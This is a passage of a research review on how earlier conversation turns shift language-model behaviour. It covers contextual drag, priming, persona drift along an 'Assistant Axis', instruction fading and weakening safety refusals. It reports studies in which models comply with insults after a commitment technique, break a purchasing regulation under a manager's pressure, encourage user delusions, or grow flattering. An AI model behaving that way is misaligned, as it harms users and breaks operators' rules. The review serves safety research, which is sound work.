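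Wan and colleagues' maze experiment on "conversational inertia" did not settle whether a model that repeats an earlier answer is merely imitating earlier text or treating the answer as a good one. One way to test this is to tell the model that the earlier answer is wrong.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) supplied earlier answers to problems in maths, science, code and arithmetic puzzles. They collected wrong solutions from strong open models and placed one or two in the prompt as drafts. They used only problems that those models solved some of the time, and told the model under test to check each draft before writing its own solution.

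The drafts still lowered accuracy, by 10 to 20 points for most open models on contest maths. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 51.9% to 17.5% on problems from a 2024 contest after one wrong draft. GPT-5 fell less, from 88.8% to 88.1% on the same problems and from 87.5% to 81.7% on problems from 2025. The two contest sets had only 10 and 13 problems. On a number puzzle with 653 problems, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 78.3% to 41.6%.

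Correct drafts generally improved accuracy, so the longer prompt does not explain the drop. Cheng and colleagues also measured whether new solutions resembled the drafts, using the number puzzle, in which the player must combine four numbers into 24 with ordinary arithmetic. With 1, 2, 5 and 8, a correct solution is (8 − 2) × (5 − 1). Any solution can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and an operation wherever two branches meet. The tree edit distance between two solutions is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into the other. The wrong draft (8 + 2) × (5 − 1) has a distance of one from the correct solution, because only the plus has to change to a minus.

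Models' solutions to the same puzzle were closer to a wrong draft when the models had seen that draft first, so the puzzle itself cannot explain the extra resemblance. The models wrote new solutions that shared part of the draft's structure, rather than simply copying its text. Of all the results from planting earlier answers, this looks most like structural priming.

Next, Cheng and colleagues stated in the prompt that the draft was wrong and warned the model not to copy it. Accuracy still fell on every kind of task except general-knowledge questions, and solutions to the puzzle still resembled the draft. This counts against a simple version of the instruction-following account, in which a model follows earlier text only because it uses that text as a guide to what the user wants. On that account, the warning should have stopped the model from following the draft.

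But a wrong solution can be nearly right. Someone who sees that (8 + 2) × (5 − 1) makes 40 might sensibly try changing one operation before starting again, and the result would resemble the draft. To rule out this explanation, researchers could use drafts that no small change would correct. Staying close to the draft would then hinder the model, and a model that was only trying to repair the draft would have good reason to abandon it.

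Models also differed in how well they could disregard a draft. Cheng and colleagues looked at the attempts in which the model had correctly judged the draft wrong. In these, two models from Nvidia's Nemotron family came close to or exceeded their normal accuracy, while GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its own, even though this selection favours attempts that were going well. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy also fell gradually when it repeatedly revised its own previous attempt, whereas taking the most common answer from several independent attempts raised it.

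None of these drafts was a reply from earlier in the same conversation, and no model had a reason to refuse. The experiment shows that a piece of text can still influence a model after it has been discredited. In an equivalent test for compliance, the user would say that the parking jokes were a mistake and then ask for the divorce jokes.

### From "bozo" to "jerk"

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) does measure compliance with a request that the model often refuses. It tested whether techniques for persuading people also work on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Robert Cialdini, who ran the 1975 zoo-trip experiment, was one of the researchers. To test a technique they call commitment, the researchers asked the model to call the user a jerk. The model complied 19% of the time when this was the only request, and 100% of the time when it had already called the user a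 bozo on request.

This is a far larger increase than structural priming could produce at the strength seen in humans. Multiplying the odds by 1.67, the human average without shared words, would raise 19% to 28%. Multiplying them by 3.26, the average with shared words, would raise it to 43%. But repeated wording has much larger effects in language models, and the wording hardly changes here. In the example that Meincke and colleagues print, the first reply is "You're a bozo!" and the second is "Alright, you're a jerk!" The only new word in the insult is "jerk", which the user had just supplied.

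The same conversation gives the model many other reasons to comply. Someone who asks to be called a bozo and then a jerk is evidently playing a game and has not taken offence. The control conversation had no earlier exchange, so it lacked both the user's first request and the model's reply. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the rise from 19% to 100% came from the reply rather than the request.

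Two more conditions would help. In one, the user would ask to be called a bozo and the model would decline, which would isolate the effect of the reply. In the other, the model would comply in different words, perhaps with a short rhyme about bozos. If sentence form is responsible, the model should be less likely to say "you're a jerk" after the rhyme than after the original wording, even though it complied in both cases.

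The 100% figure also comes from an old, small model. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the same group later tested newer models and found markedly weaker persuasion effects.

### Number, distance and form

If priming is the cause, later answers should shift more as earlier answers of one kind accumulate. Temkit found no such increase between 5 and 50 turns, and the rank correlation between history length and score was −0.001. Temkit tested no shorter histories, so the effect could have levelled off before the fifth turn. Balanced histories also shifted the answers nearly as much as mostly-"no" ones, so much of this constant shift may come from having made any judgments at all.

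In other results, the effect does grow with the number of earlier answers. In the follow-up on token probabilities, Llama's probability of "Yes" rose by a further 0.13 between 5 and 50 turns when the history was mostly "yes", compared with 0.04 when it was mostly "no". In Cheng and colleagues' number puzzle, Qwen3-32B solved 78.5% of the problems without a draft, 43.4% after one wrong draft and 25.5% after two. On the 2024 contest problems, however, GPT-OSS-20B did slightly better with two drafts than with one. Research on attacks has found that compliance grows with the number of compliant examples in the context. One 2025 paper in that field attributes the influence of an earlier reply to priming.

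Recent answers should also have a stronger effect than distant ones. To test this, Temkit placed five mostly-"no" turns at the start of a 50-turn history, at the end, or spread throughout, and filled the rest with balanced judgments. GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama together averaged −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38, which are statistically indistinguishable. Temkit concludes that position is irrelevant. But the two models also averaged about −0.38 on the same items after a fully balanced 50-turn history. The five planted turns may have had no effect, in which case moving them could not have changed the scores.

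Temkit also nearly separated the wording of the earlier answers from their meaning. In one follow-up, the question was whether code should be rejected rather than whether it was ready for use, so "no" meant approval instead of rejection. If the word carries over, earlier "no" answers should favour "no" under both questions. If the verdict carries over, earlier rejections should favour rejection, whichever word expresses it. But Temkit compared only the sizes of the shifts, not their directions, and with 21 items per model, the differences were too small to be reliable.

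## Can a drifting persona explain the effect?

An earlier answer resembles the answers that follow it, but it is also evidence about which character is speaking. According to the persona account, this evidence shapes the model's next reply, which is one that the character would plausibly give. In the party example, that character is the office wit.

### Earlier replies as evidence about a character

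In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) treat the trained character, the Assistant, as one of many characters that a language model can portray. To predict how training on an answer will change a model, they ask what sort of character would give that answer. The same question applies to answers in the context. They expect, for example, that once a reply begins by complying, the model will treat the Assistant as complying and keep complying.

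The priming and persona accounts both predict that a reply opening with "Sure" will go on to comply. On the priming account, this is because the word itself makes similar text more likely, whereas on the persona account the word matters only as evidence about the speaker. "Sure, because that always ends well" begins with the same word but suggests a speaker who is about to refuse.

Bayes' rule gives the persona account a precise form. With only two possible characters, the wit and the careful assistant, it is:

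P(wit | replies) / P(assistant | replies) = [P(wit) / P(assistant)] × [P(replies | wit) / P(replies | assistant)]

The left-hand side is the posterior odds, the odds after taking the replies into account. They equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the replies would be from the wit as from the assistant.

Suppose the wit starts with a 5% chance, which is odds of 1 to 19. Asked for jokes about parking, the wit would write barbed ones 80% of the time and the assistant 20% of the time. A barbed reply therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the odds to 4 to 19, or about 17%. Suppose also that the wit would grant the request for divorce jokes 90% of the time and the assistant 10%. If each further barbed reply is equally strong evidence, the chances change as follows:

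| Barbed replies so far | Chance that the speaker is the wit | Chance of divorce jokes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 14% |
| 1 | 17% | 24% |
| 2 | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 77% | 72% |

A reply changes the odds between the two characters only if one is more likely than the other to give it. If the assistant would write some kind of parking joke 90% of the time and the wit 99%, granting the request has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. Granting a mild request is therefore weak evidence about character, and the tone of the reply should matter more.

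If a model followed Bayes' rule exactly, its own replies would make some conversations more permissive and others less so, but would not raise compliance on average. In this example, the model would write barbed jokes 23% of the time, which would raise the wit's chance to 17%, and gentle ones 77% of the time, which would lower it to 1.3%. The weighted average is still 5%. A general rise would have to come from the user's messages or from some departure from the rule.

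### A Bayesian model of many examples

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested how closely real models follow such a rule. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the model's answers all fitted a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. Each question asked whether a statement was something the model would say. The persona's answer was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so the model could not consistently match the persona by repeating one word.

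As the number of exchanges grew, the probability of an answer that fitted the persona rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. Bigelow and colleagues also steered the model, which means adding a vector to its hidden states to push it towards the persona. They described both effects with one formula:

log posterior odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am

Here b is the log of the prior odds, N is the number of earlier exchanges, and γ sets how much they count. The steering has strength m, and a sets its effect. If every exchange added the same amount of evidence, α would be zero, but Bigelow and colleagues needed a positive α because later exchanges added less. Steering shifted the log odds by about the same amount regardless of the number of earlier exchanges, as a change in the prior odds would.

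The persona becomes more likely than not when the log odds pass zero. If b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, they reach zero after 16 exchanges, because the square root of 16 is 4. Steering that adds 1 to the log odds reduces the number to 9. Bigelow and colleagues predicted these crossover points, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones. At steering strengths they had left out of the fitting, predicted and observed probabilities had a correlation of 0.98.

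This is good evidence that models accumulate information from earlier answers in a regular way, but weaker evidence for personas. The formula also worked for a task whose examples swapped the labels "Positive", "Neutral" and "Negative", which involved no character. In the persona tests, the new questions came from the same collection as the examples, so a model that had only learned to agree with ruthless statements would do as well as one that had taken on a ruthless character. Bigelow and colleagues also supplied all the earlier answers themselves and tested models with no more than 9 billion parameters.

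### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the model's character in its hidden states. They studied three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and followed the same steps for each:

1. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, and asked the model the same 240 questions under every prompt.
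2. Another model judged which replies fully took on the role, and the researchers discarded roles with too few of them.
3. For each remaining role, they averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of those replies. They did the same for the default Assistant, using replies written with no system prompt or with one that told the model to behave normally.
4. They subtracted the average of the role vectors from the Assistant's vector. The result is the Assistant Axis.

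A reply's position is the component of its average hidden state along this axis, and a higher value means the reply is more like the Assistant's. The axis nearly coincided with the main direction in which the role vectors differed. Roles like evaluator and consultant lay near the Assistant's end, and roles like bard and ghost near the other.

Steering the models away from the Assistant's end made them more likely to claim human names and life histories, and strong steering often produced mystical speech. Steering towards that end reduced harmful replies to prompts that assign the model an unscrupulous role. The models usually engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer, so the axis is not simply a direction for refusal.

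To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four topics. All three models studied stayed near the Assistant's end when helping with code or writing. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved well away from it. They had no system prompt in these conversations, so fading attention to one cannot explain the drift.

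### Does the position itself carry over?

A gradual movement along the axis could come from changes in the user's messages over the conversation rather than from carry-over. Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages into vectors that represent their meaning, then used these to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

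Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message predicts the model's position after that message, rather than how far the model moved to get there. This is what we would expect if each message largely set the position afresh. If each message instead pushed the model onward from where it already was, the message should predict the movement well. They conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. This suggests that much of the drift is a response to what the user is saying now rather than carry-over from the model's earlier answers.

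Some carry-over remains possible, because Lu and colleagues did not report a prediction that used both the latest message and the previous position. Users also react to the model's replies, so someone who receives a mystical reply may send a more mystical message next. Sending the same message after replies at different positions would separate the influence of the message from that of the previous position.

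One of their case studies also shows that a model can move quickly back toward the Assistant persona. A user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its position fell as it gave unethical advice. The position rose again when the user turned to ordinary practical questions, such as how a hobby investor should do research. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns, although its unethical replies were still in the context. This is consistent with the Bayesian account, since ordinary helpful replies are evidence for the Assistant. It is harder to reconcile with a persona that persists on its own once adopted.

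### Position and harmful replies

Lu and colleagues then tested whether a model far from the Assistant's end gives harmful replies more often. They combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to make 2,750 opening exchanges, and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The position of the first reply correlated with the rate of harmful second replies at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation between openings.

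Models that began near the Assistant's end very rarely gave harmful replies, but distance alone did not determine the result. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon was more harmful. The correlation also has an obvious common cause in the instruction to play a demon, which was still in the context when the harmful request arrived. That instruction could have shaped both replies without the first influencing the second.

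Changing the position directly is a better test of its influence. Lu and colleagues did this with "activation capping", which stops a hidden state from moving too far from the Assistant's end:

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the hidden state, v is the axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the position and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 10, the formula adds 3 units of v when the position is 7 and changes nothing when it is 12. The researchers set τ at roughly the Assistant's average position and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

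Capping reduced harmful replies to role-playing prompts by nearly 60%, without reducing overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The position therefore influences harmful behaviour, at least in these models. But the prompts assigned a role from the start, whereas safety erosion develops during a conversation.

The replayed conversations are closer to that case. In several of them, a model had come to encourage a user's delusions or isolation over many turns. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with the cap in place, the model suggested contact with other people or responded more cautiously. But the cap was active throughout, so the improvement could have come entirely from capping the late replies. Capping only the early replies would show whether they had caused the later ones to drift away from the Assistant.

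### Removing the transcript

Deleting the conversation before each question tests for accumulation more directly. Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) did this in *When AI Takes the Couch*, which treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients. The models often described their training as a harsh childhood and safety testing as a betrayal. The researchers counted such motifs in each answer, including shame, punishment and fear of replacement.

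Khadangi and colleagues ran 200 sessions, half presented as therapy and half as ordinary interviews. The model either saw the whole transcript or got each question in a fresh context. Keeping the transcript made little difference to the total score. Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, was 0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.41), which rules out an effect as large as 0.5 but not one of 0.3. Presenting the session as therapy had a larger effect, with a g of 0.50.

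Although the total effect was small, the gap between conditions grew over the session. First answers averaged 2.33 motifs in both conditions, as expected, since neither had any history yet. The average then rose by 0.044 per turn with the transcript and fell by 0.037 per turn without it. At those rates, the gap would reach about 0.8 motifs over ten turns. On the first question after a change of subject, history had a large effect on ChatGPT and Grok (g = 0.97 for each) but no clear effect on Gemini.

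The conversation history therefore amplified a way of speaking that the questions could produce on their own. The amplification can't be attributed to the model's earlier replies alone, because the fresh contexts also lacked the earlier questions. A model that describes its training as traumatic also hasn't necessarily become more willing to grant requests. The experiment is useful here mainly as a warning that a persona that seems to build up over a conversation may have been present from the first answer.

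### Attractor states

Conversations between two models provide better evidence of gradual change. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. They converted each reply into a vector representing its content and style, then subtracted the average vector for its topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations started close to those of other models but ended in a region characteristic of that model. Ko and Geiping call these regions "attractor-like" because conversations on different topics settle into them. They also mention a case Anthropic reported in 2025, in which copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from discussing philosophy to thanking each other and then to exchanging symbols.

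When two different models debated, each usually ended up closer to its partner's region. On a scale where 0 means staying at its own usual endpoint and 1 means reaching its partner's, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 0.27 on average and GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67. Claude Haiku's partners commented more on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku does. Partners of GPT-4o mini and some other models became more flattering.

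These results show that a model's manner can shift over many turns without anyone asking for a change, but the model's own earlier replies may not be the cause, because the partner wrote half of each debate. The mixed pairs suggest that the partner's half has a considerable effect. Ko and Geiping also found that models with no assigned side settled at a stable opinion rather than becoming steadily more extreme, so speaking in character does not strengthen every trait. They did not measure whether the models became more willing to grant requests.

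### A persona or a bundle of features?

A persona may just be a label for several features that earlier text has primed. The parking jokes could separately make sarcasm, informality and unkindness more likely, and an observer might call the result an office wit. Some of the evidence that Marks and colleagues review fits this objection. Researchers have found directions in hidden states for traits such as "evil", and examples in the context can shift the states along these directions. But the directions can be broken down into narrower features, such as insults and psychological manipulation.

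The breadth of the change can help show whether a character carries over or only separate features. If features carry over separately, only those in the earlier replies should become more common. If a character carries over, traits that go with it should appear even when no earlier reply has displayed them. Flippant advice about a quarrel with a neighbour would be weak evidence for a character, because the jokes were already flippant. Stronger evidence would be kind and serious advice in which the model claimed to have spent twenty years in an office, when nothing in the jokes had suggested this.

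In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether long coding sessions change how models answer unrelated questions. They copied the context at various points, told the model to set the coding aside, and asked a question such as what its favourite programming language was. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless text of equal length. Another model rated each reply from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like a typical assistant. After the real session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower than after the meaningless text, often because they stated personal preferences instead of saying they had none. The sessions almost never affected answers to factual questions, such as 7 times 8.

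The change extended beyond the task, but it did not behave like a persona built up from the model's own replies. It was present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. In tests on one model, shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had nearly the same effect as the real session. All 23 models in the comparison read a transcript written by Claude, so for most of them the replies in the context came from another model.

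The size of the effect is also uncertain. When five models from different families rated the same replies across 57 sessions, their ratings differed even on the direction of the average change. In later tests, the shift was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and close to zero for GPT-6. Ding and colleagues say they measured a manner of responding and do not claim to have found a change in an underlying persona.

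In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether more serious behaviour spreads to unrelated subjects. They showed models a few pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, then asked about other subjects, such as loneliness after moving abroad. On a Gemini model, harmful answers were 30 to 32 percentage points more common when the advice appeared as examples of how to respond than when it appeared as reference documents. The effect persisted when they removed every question related to money or physical risk. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no such effect.

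The persona account predicts this kind of spread, but the examples could also have primed recklessness, which is itself a broad feature. The result for earlier replies fits the account less well. When the same advice appeared as the model's own previous turns, with no cue to continue in that way, harmful answers to unrelated questions stayed below 5% in both Gemini and Grok. If those replies were strong evidence about who was speaking, they should have changed the later answers without further prompting. Both models changed much more when the user asked them to continue in the same way, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following could explain this.

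## Can the effect come from reading the conversation as an instruction?

In Liu and colleagues' tests, a model's own reckless replies changed its later answers much more when the user also asked it to continue in the same way. The model may only have been doing what the user asked, without taking on a reckless character. The instruction-following account applies the same explanation to conversations where nobody states the instruction explicitly.

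In one version of the account, the conversation is evidence of what is welcome. The model's parking jokes then matter mainly because the user accepted them and asked for more, and a changed answer may be reasonable. The model has a good reason to be harsher if the user mentions that the colleague asked for a merciless roast, but a thank you alone is a weak reason.

In another version of the account, the model infers nothing new from the conversation but fails to follow an earlier rule because the rule has lost influence. For example, a system prompt might forbid jokes about people's private lives, and thousands of words may separate that rule from the user's request for a joke about a divorce. If the rule loses influence as the conversation grows, the model will break it more often later on, whatever its earlier answers were. Repeating the rule should fix this.

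### Change without an earlier act of compliance

If models treat the context as evidence of what is permitted, a hint about permission should change even the first answer, when there is no earlier reply to repeat. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested this with twelve models. Its measure of "compliance" is whether models keep rules.

Each model played a purchasing assistant at a fictional company. Its system prompt contained an instruction to seek good value and a mention of a state environmental regulation on purchases above $1,000. An employee then asked which of five suppliers to use for printer toner. Two of the suppliers had an environmental certificate, but they cost nearly twice as much as the other three and delivered more slowly. The researchers counted an answer as rule-keeping if it recommended a certified supplier, and they ran each condition 25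 times.

In one condition, the system prompt also contained a note from a director who authorised any supplier and promised to handle questions. When the prompt mentioned no fine, eleven of the twelve models kept the rule less often with this note. The rate fell from 96% to 38% in GPT-OSS-120B and from 100% to 0% in Qwen 3.5 Flash. A remark from the staff member could have a similar effect. When the fine was small and unlikely, and the staff member added that the certified suppliers were too slow for this order, no model kept the rule more than 9% of the time.

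An earlier answer cannot have caused these changes, because there was none. The models may also have been acting reasonably, since the prompt in these tests stated only that a regulation covered such purchases, not that certified suppliers were compulsory.

Harmful requests do not generally need an earlier act of compliance to succeed. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues, 2024) found that they succeeded about as often in one message (21.0%) as over several turns (24.1%), although requests that succeeded in one format often failed in the other. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), models that had first refused became more likely to comply as the user persisted. Priming predicts the opposite, that earlier refusals should make later refusals more likely.

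### Does an answer hold when the user challenges it?

Okamoto and colleagues then added a second turn to the purchasing test. After a rule-keeping answer, the user asked the model to double-check, said the budget was tight, or said a manager wanted the cheapest option. After a rule-breaking answer, the user asked the model to double-check, asked whether the regulation required certified suppliers, or said that it did. The researchers call the request to double-check neutral because it was worded the same in both cases and gave no reason to change the answer.

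Every model except GLM 4.7 Flash kept its rule-keeping answers between 80% and 100% of the time under the neutral challenge. Okamoto and colleagues report that models often corrected their rule-breaking answers under the same challenge. That would be evidence against simple repetition, which should preserve both kinds of answer.

The detailed results show a weaker contrast. With a small fine, ten models broke the rule often enough to test. After the neutral challenge, Kimi K2.5 corrected 62% of its rule-breaking answers. The other nine models each corrected at most a third, and four of them corrected none. When the user stated that the regulation required a certified supplier, the models corrected between 67% and 100%. Most answers of either kind therefore stood until the user gave a reason to change them. Repetition would produce this pattern, but a model that had learned nothing new would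 also show it.

A manager's order was a much harder test, overturning at least 85% of rule-keeping answers in eight of the nine models with data when the fine was small. In other conversations, the researchers added a sentence to the system prompt requiring the model to follow all applicable laws "regardless of user request". With that sentence, Kimi kept 100% of its rule-keeping answers after the order, up from 9%, and Nemotron 3 Super kept 100%, up from 0%. The first answer had recommended a certified supplier both with and without the added sentence, so having that answer in the conversation cannot by itself explain the difference.

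The researchers kept this sentence in place for their next comparison. In some conversations, the model had first kept the rule without any pressure. In others, it had done so even though the user reported a manager's order to choose a cheap supplier. The table shows the percentage of conversations in each group where the model still kept the rule in the second turn, despite a manager's order and with a small fine.

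| Model | First answer given without pressure | Given against a manager's order | Given against an order that also pleaded a tight budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25 | 95 | 82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31 | 67 | 85 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 46 | 80 | 90 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 13 | 28 | 36 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 50 | 0 | 60 |

Each conversation contained one earlier recommendation of a certified supplier, followed by the same message. DeepSeek kept to that recommendation 95% of the time if it had already resisted a manager's order, and 25% of the time if it had not. If an answer persisted only because its presence in the context made the same answer more likely, the two rates should be about equal, so something else in the conversation must have mattered.

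If the effect comes from instruction-following, the manager's wish was new information in only one of the two conversations. A model that had already taken an order into account would be unlikely to change its answer when the user repeated it. DeepSeek's results after other kinds of pressure partly support this explanation. DeepSeek kept its answer after the manager's order 82% of the time when it had already resisted the user's own blunt instruction to ignore the regulation, but only 14% of the time when it had resisted a plea about the budget.

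The model also gave different reasons in the two conversations. An answer that goes against an order probably explains why the manager's approval is not enough, and the model can reuse that explanation for the next order. A more elaborate priming account could therefore also explain the result, because the earlier reply would more closely match the reply now needed. To separate these explanations, researchers could plant the same recommendation, word for word, in both conversations. If models use partly separate attention heads to follow instructions and examples, researchers could also switch off the example-following heads and see whether the difference remains.

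The result does not hold in every case. With no fine mentioned, DeepSeek kept its answers after the order 89% of the time without earlier pressure and 83% with it. Six models outside the table kept at least 81% of their answers either way, and three of them kept slightly fewer after pressure.

GLM is the clearest exception, because a second order from the manager led it to abandon every answer it had given against the first. But it had kept the rule in only about six of the 25 trials under that pressure, so the 0% survival rate is based on very few answers. Okamoto and colleagues also describe GLM as reversing the usual pattern, tending to abandon rule-keeping answers and persist in rule-breaking ones, but the results from the neutral challenge don't clearly show this. With a large fine, GLM kept 83% of its rule-keeping answers after that challenge and corrected 92% of its rule-breaking ones.

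The researchers report that the neutral challenge corrected 62% of the rule-breaking answers Kimi gave without pressure, but only 20% of those it gave after the user pressured it by citing a tight budget. But the 62% comes from conversations without the added sentence about laws. When both conditions included that sentence, the figures were 50% and 20%, and the 20% is based on only five or six answers. If the drop is real, the instruction-following account can explain it, because the budget was still tight when the user asked the model to double-check.

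### The same message after different histories

Earlier turns also contain information about who the user is. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this information changes a model's reply to the same message. A language model played users who disclosed things about themselves at four levels, from public facts to emotional vulnerability. Some conversations gradually became more personal, while others were deeply personal throughout. The researchers then added the same message to both kinds of conversation and had other models rate the replies on 26 behaviours, such as empathy.

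The study tested four models, with two pairs of histories and a final message at each of the four levels, for a total of 832 comparisons. In 119 of them (14.3%), the replies differed significantly after a correction for the number of tests. The most sensitive behaviour was whether the model accepted or questioned the user's view of a situation, which differed in 18 of 32 comparisons.

In one case, a user mentioned focusing on work and climbing. After a conversation that had gradually become personal, Qwen3-32B praised this as a smart way to manage energy. After a deeply personal conversation, it described the same routine as a "shield" against the user's real feelings, which the earlier messages suggested but the latest one did not.

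The study cannot separate the effect of the user's disclosures from the effect of the model's replies to them, because both were in the conversation history. For example, after a user described panic attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a counsellor, a doctor or the school's mental health service. Several practical messages later, the user mentioned having to find the instructions for a project. The model advised stopping and asking a trusted adult or counsellor for help if the search brought on another attack. It may have been responding to the disclosure or repeating its own earlier advice.

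The timing of the disclosures mattered less than their amount. Changing only the order of the turns made a significant difference in 6 of 832 comparisons, and moving the most personal turn did so in 8 of 375. Making the disclosures deeper and spreading them over more turns did so in 85 of 416. Kwok and colleagues found 38 differences immediately after a personal episode, and 30 of them were still detectable after four more turns at the shallowest level, although the median size had fallen to 58% of its initial value.

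A model that gathered evidence about the user would behave this way, but accumulated primes could produce much the same behavior. The study also did not measure whether models became more willing to grant requests they would normally refuse.

### Do the original instructions fade?

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether standing instructions lose their influence, in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to always reply in French. At each round, they replaced the latest message with a test question and used a program to check whether the reply still followed the prompt. Across 200 pairs of prompts, instruction-following declined substantially within eight rounds.

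Li and colleagues suggested that attention was partly responsible. In a smaller Llama model, the share of attention going to the system prompt stayed roughly level within a reply but dropped sharply from one reply to the next. They also found that the copy under test gradually began to follow its partner's instruction, which it had never seen. Fading attention alone cannot explain this. Losing an instruction to speak French might make a model return to English, but it would not make the model adopt its partner's instruction to be joyful. The model must have picked up the partner's behavior from the partner's messages, either by imitating them or by treating them as a guide to the right tone.

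Newer models still show a decline. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, gave eleven models one instruction in the first turn, such as to avoid pronouns, and then asked 50 ordinary questions. The share of replies that followed the instruction fell by an average of 26% between the first turn and the last. When the researchers replaced the instruction every ten turns, performance returned to its starting level each time, even at turn 41.

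A long conversation therefore does not by itself stop a model from following a recent instruction. The recovery is also evidence against the idea that the model simply repeats its earlier replies, since by turn 41 the context held forty replies written under other instructions. The older material may still have had some influence, because performance often fell faster after a replacement than at the start.

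If every departure from an instruction primed the next, drift might be expected to speed up. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that it levelled off instead. At each turn, they measured how far a model's token probabilities differed from those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference for staying on task. They then fitted a line relating the change in this difference, D, to its current value:

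change in D = a + bD

If b is negative, a large difference tends to shrink, and D settles at −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, this level was 20.4 normally and 17.6 when the researchers added reminders of the user's goal during the conversation. Random noise also produces a negative slope, because an unusually high measurement tends to be followed by a lower one, so the slope is only weak evidence that something pulls the model back. But the measurements showed no runaway drift over these short conversations, and the reminders generally reduced drift.

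Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how a prompt's influence fades inside small models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Xiang placed two different prompts before the same human-written text and compared the model's hidden states as the text continued, so any difference had to come from the prompts. The difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α was between about 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models. With α at 0.6, the difference falls to about a quarter when t grows tenfold.

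Dilution is one reason for this. If a model spread its attention evenly, a prompt of P tokens would receive P/(P + t) of the attention after t more tokens. A 200-token prompt would therefore get half the attention after 200 more tokens and 1% after 19,800. Real models do not spread attention evenly, and Xiang found that attention weights were a misleading guide to the prompt's remaining influence.

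A model's own replies can also help it keep following an instruction. In Xiang's tests, the language of the prompt remained detectable in text that the models generated freely, so an instruction to speak French may persist partly because the context fills up with French. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports a related effect, in which weaker models followed instructions better when they took over a conversation from a stronger one. Priming from early replies would then strengthen or weaken instruction-following, depending on whether those replies followed the rule.

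User pressure, as well as fading, can lead a model to break an instruction. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models research briefs with firm limits, such as a budget, and had them develop a proposal over six turns. In some conversations the user only asked the model to continue, while in others the user kept asking for more novelty or another component. With the same number of turns, this pressure lowered adherence to the limits by about a third of a point more, on a scale from 0 to 4, than the neutral messages did.

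The models could still restate the brief with 97.3% accuracy on average, but they sometimes broke or stretched limits that they restated correctly. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, this happened in 7.9% of pressured conversations for GPT-5.4 and 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B, the lowest and highest rates. Claude judged most of these cases to be stretched limits, not outright violations. A second judge gave higher rates for every model. Kruthof concludes that forgetting does not explain the failures. The newer requests seem to have outweighed the brief, as the evidence version predicts. But asking about the brief, which was still in the context, may have restored an influence that it lacked while the model was writing the proposal.

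Fading also poorly explains the loss of refusals learned in training. The model's weights do not change during a conversation, and the harmful request that should trigger the refusal is usually the latest message, so distance cannot have weakened the request's effect.

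## What do the model's hidden states show as safety weakens?

When a model complies with a harmful request late in a conversation, either it no longer represents the request as harmful, or it still does and complies anyway. The reply looks the same in both cases, so researchers have tried to tell them apart by examining the model's hidden states as conversations escalate towards a request it would have refused at the start.

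### Directions and steering

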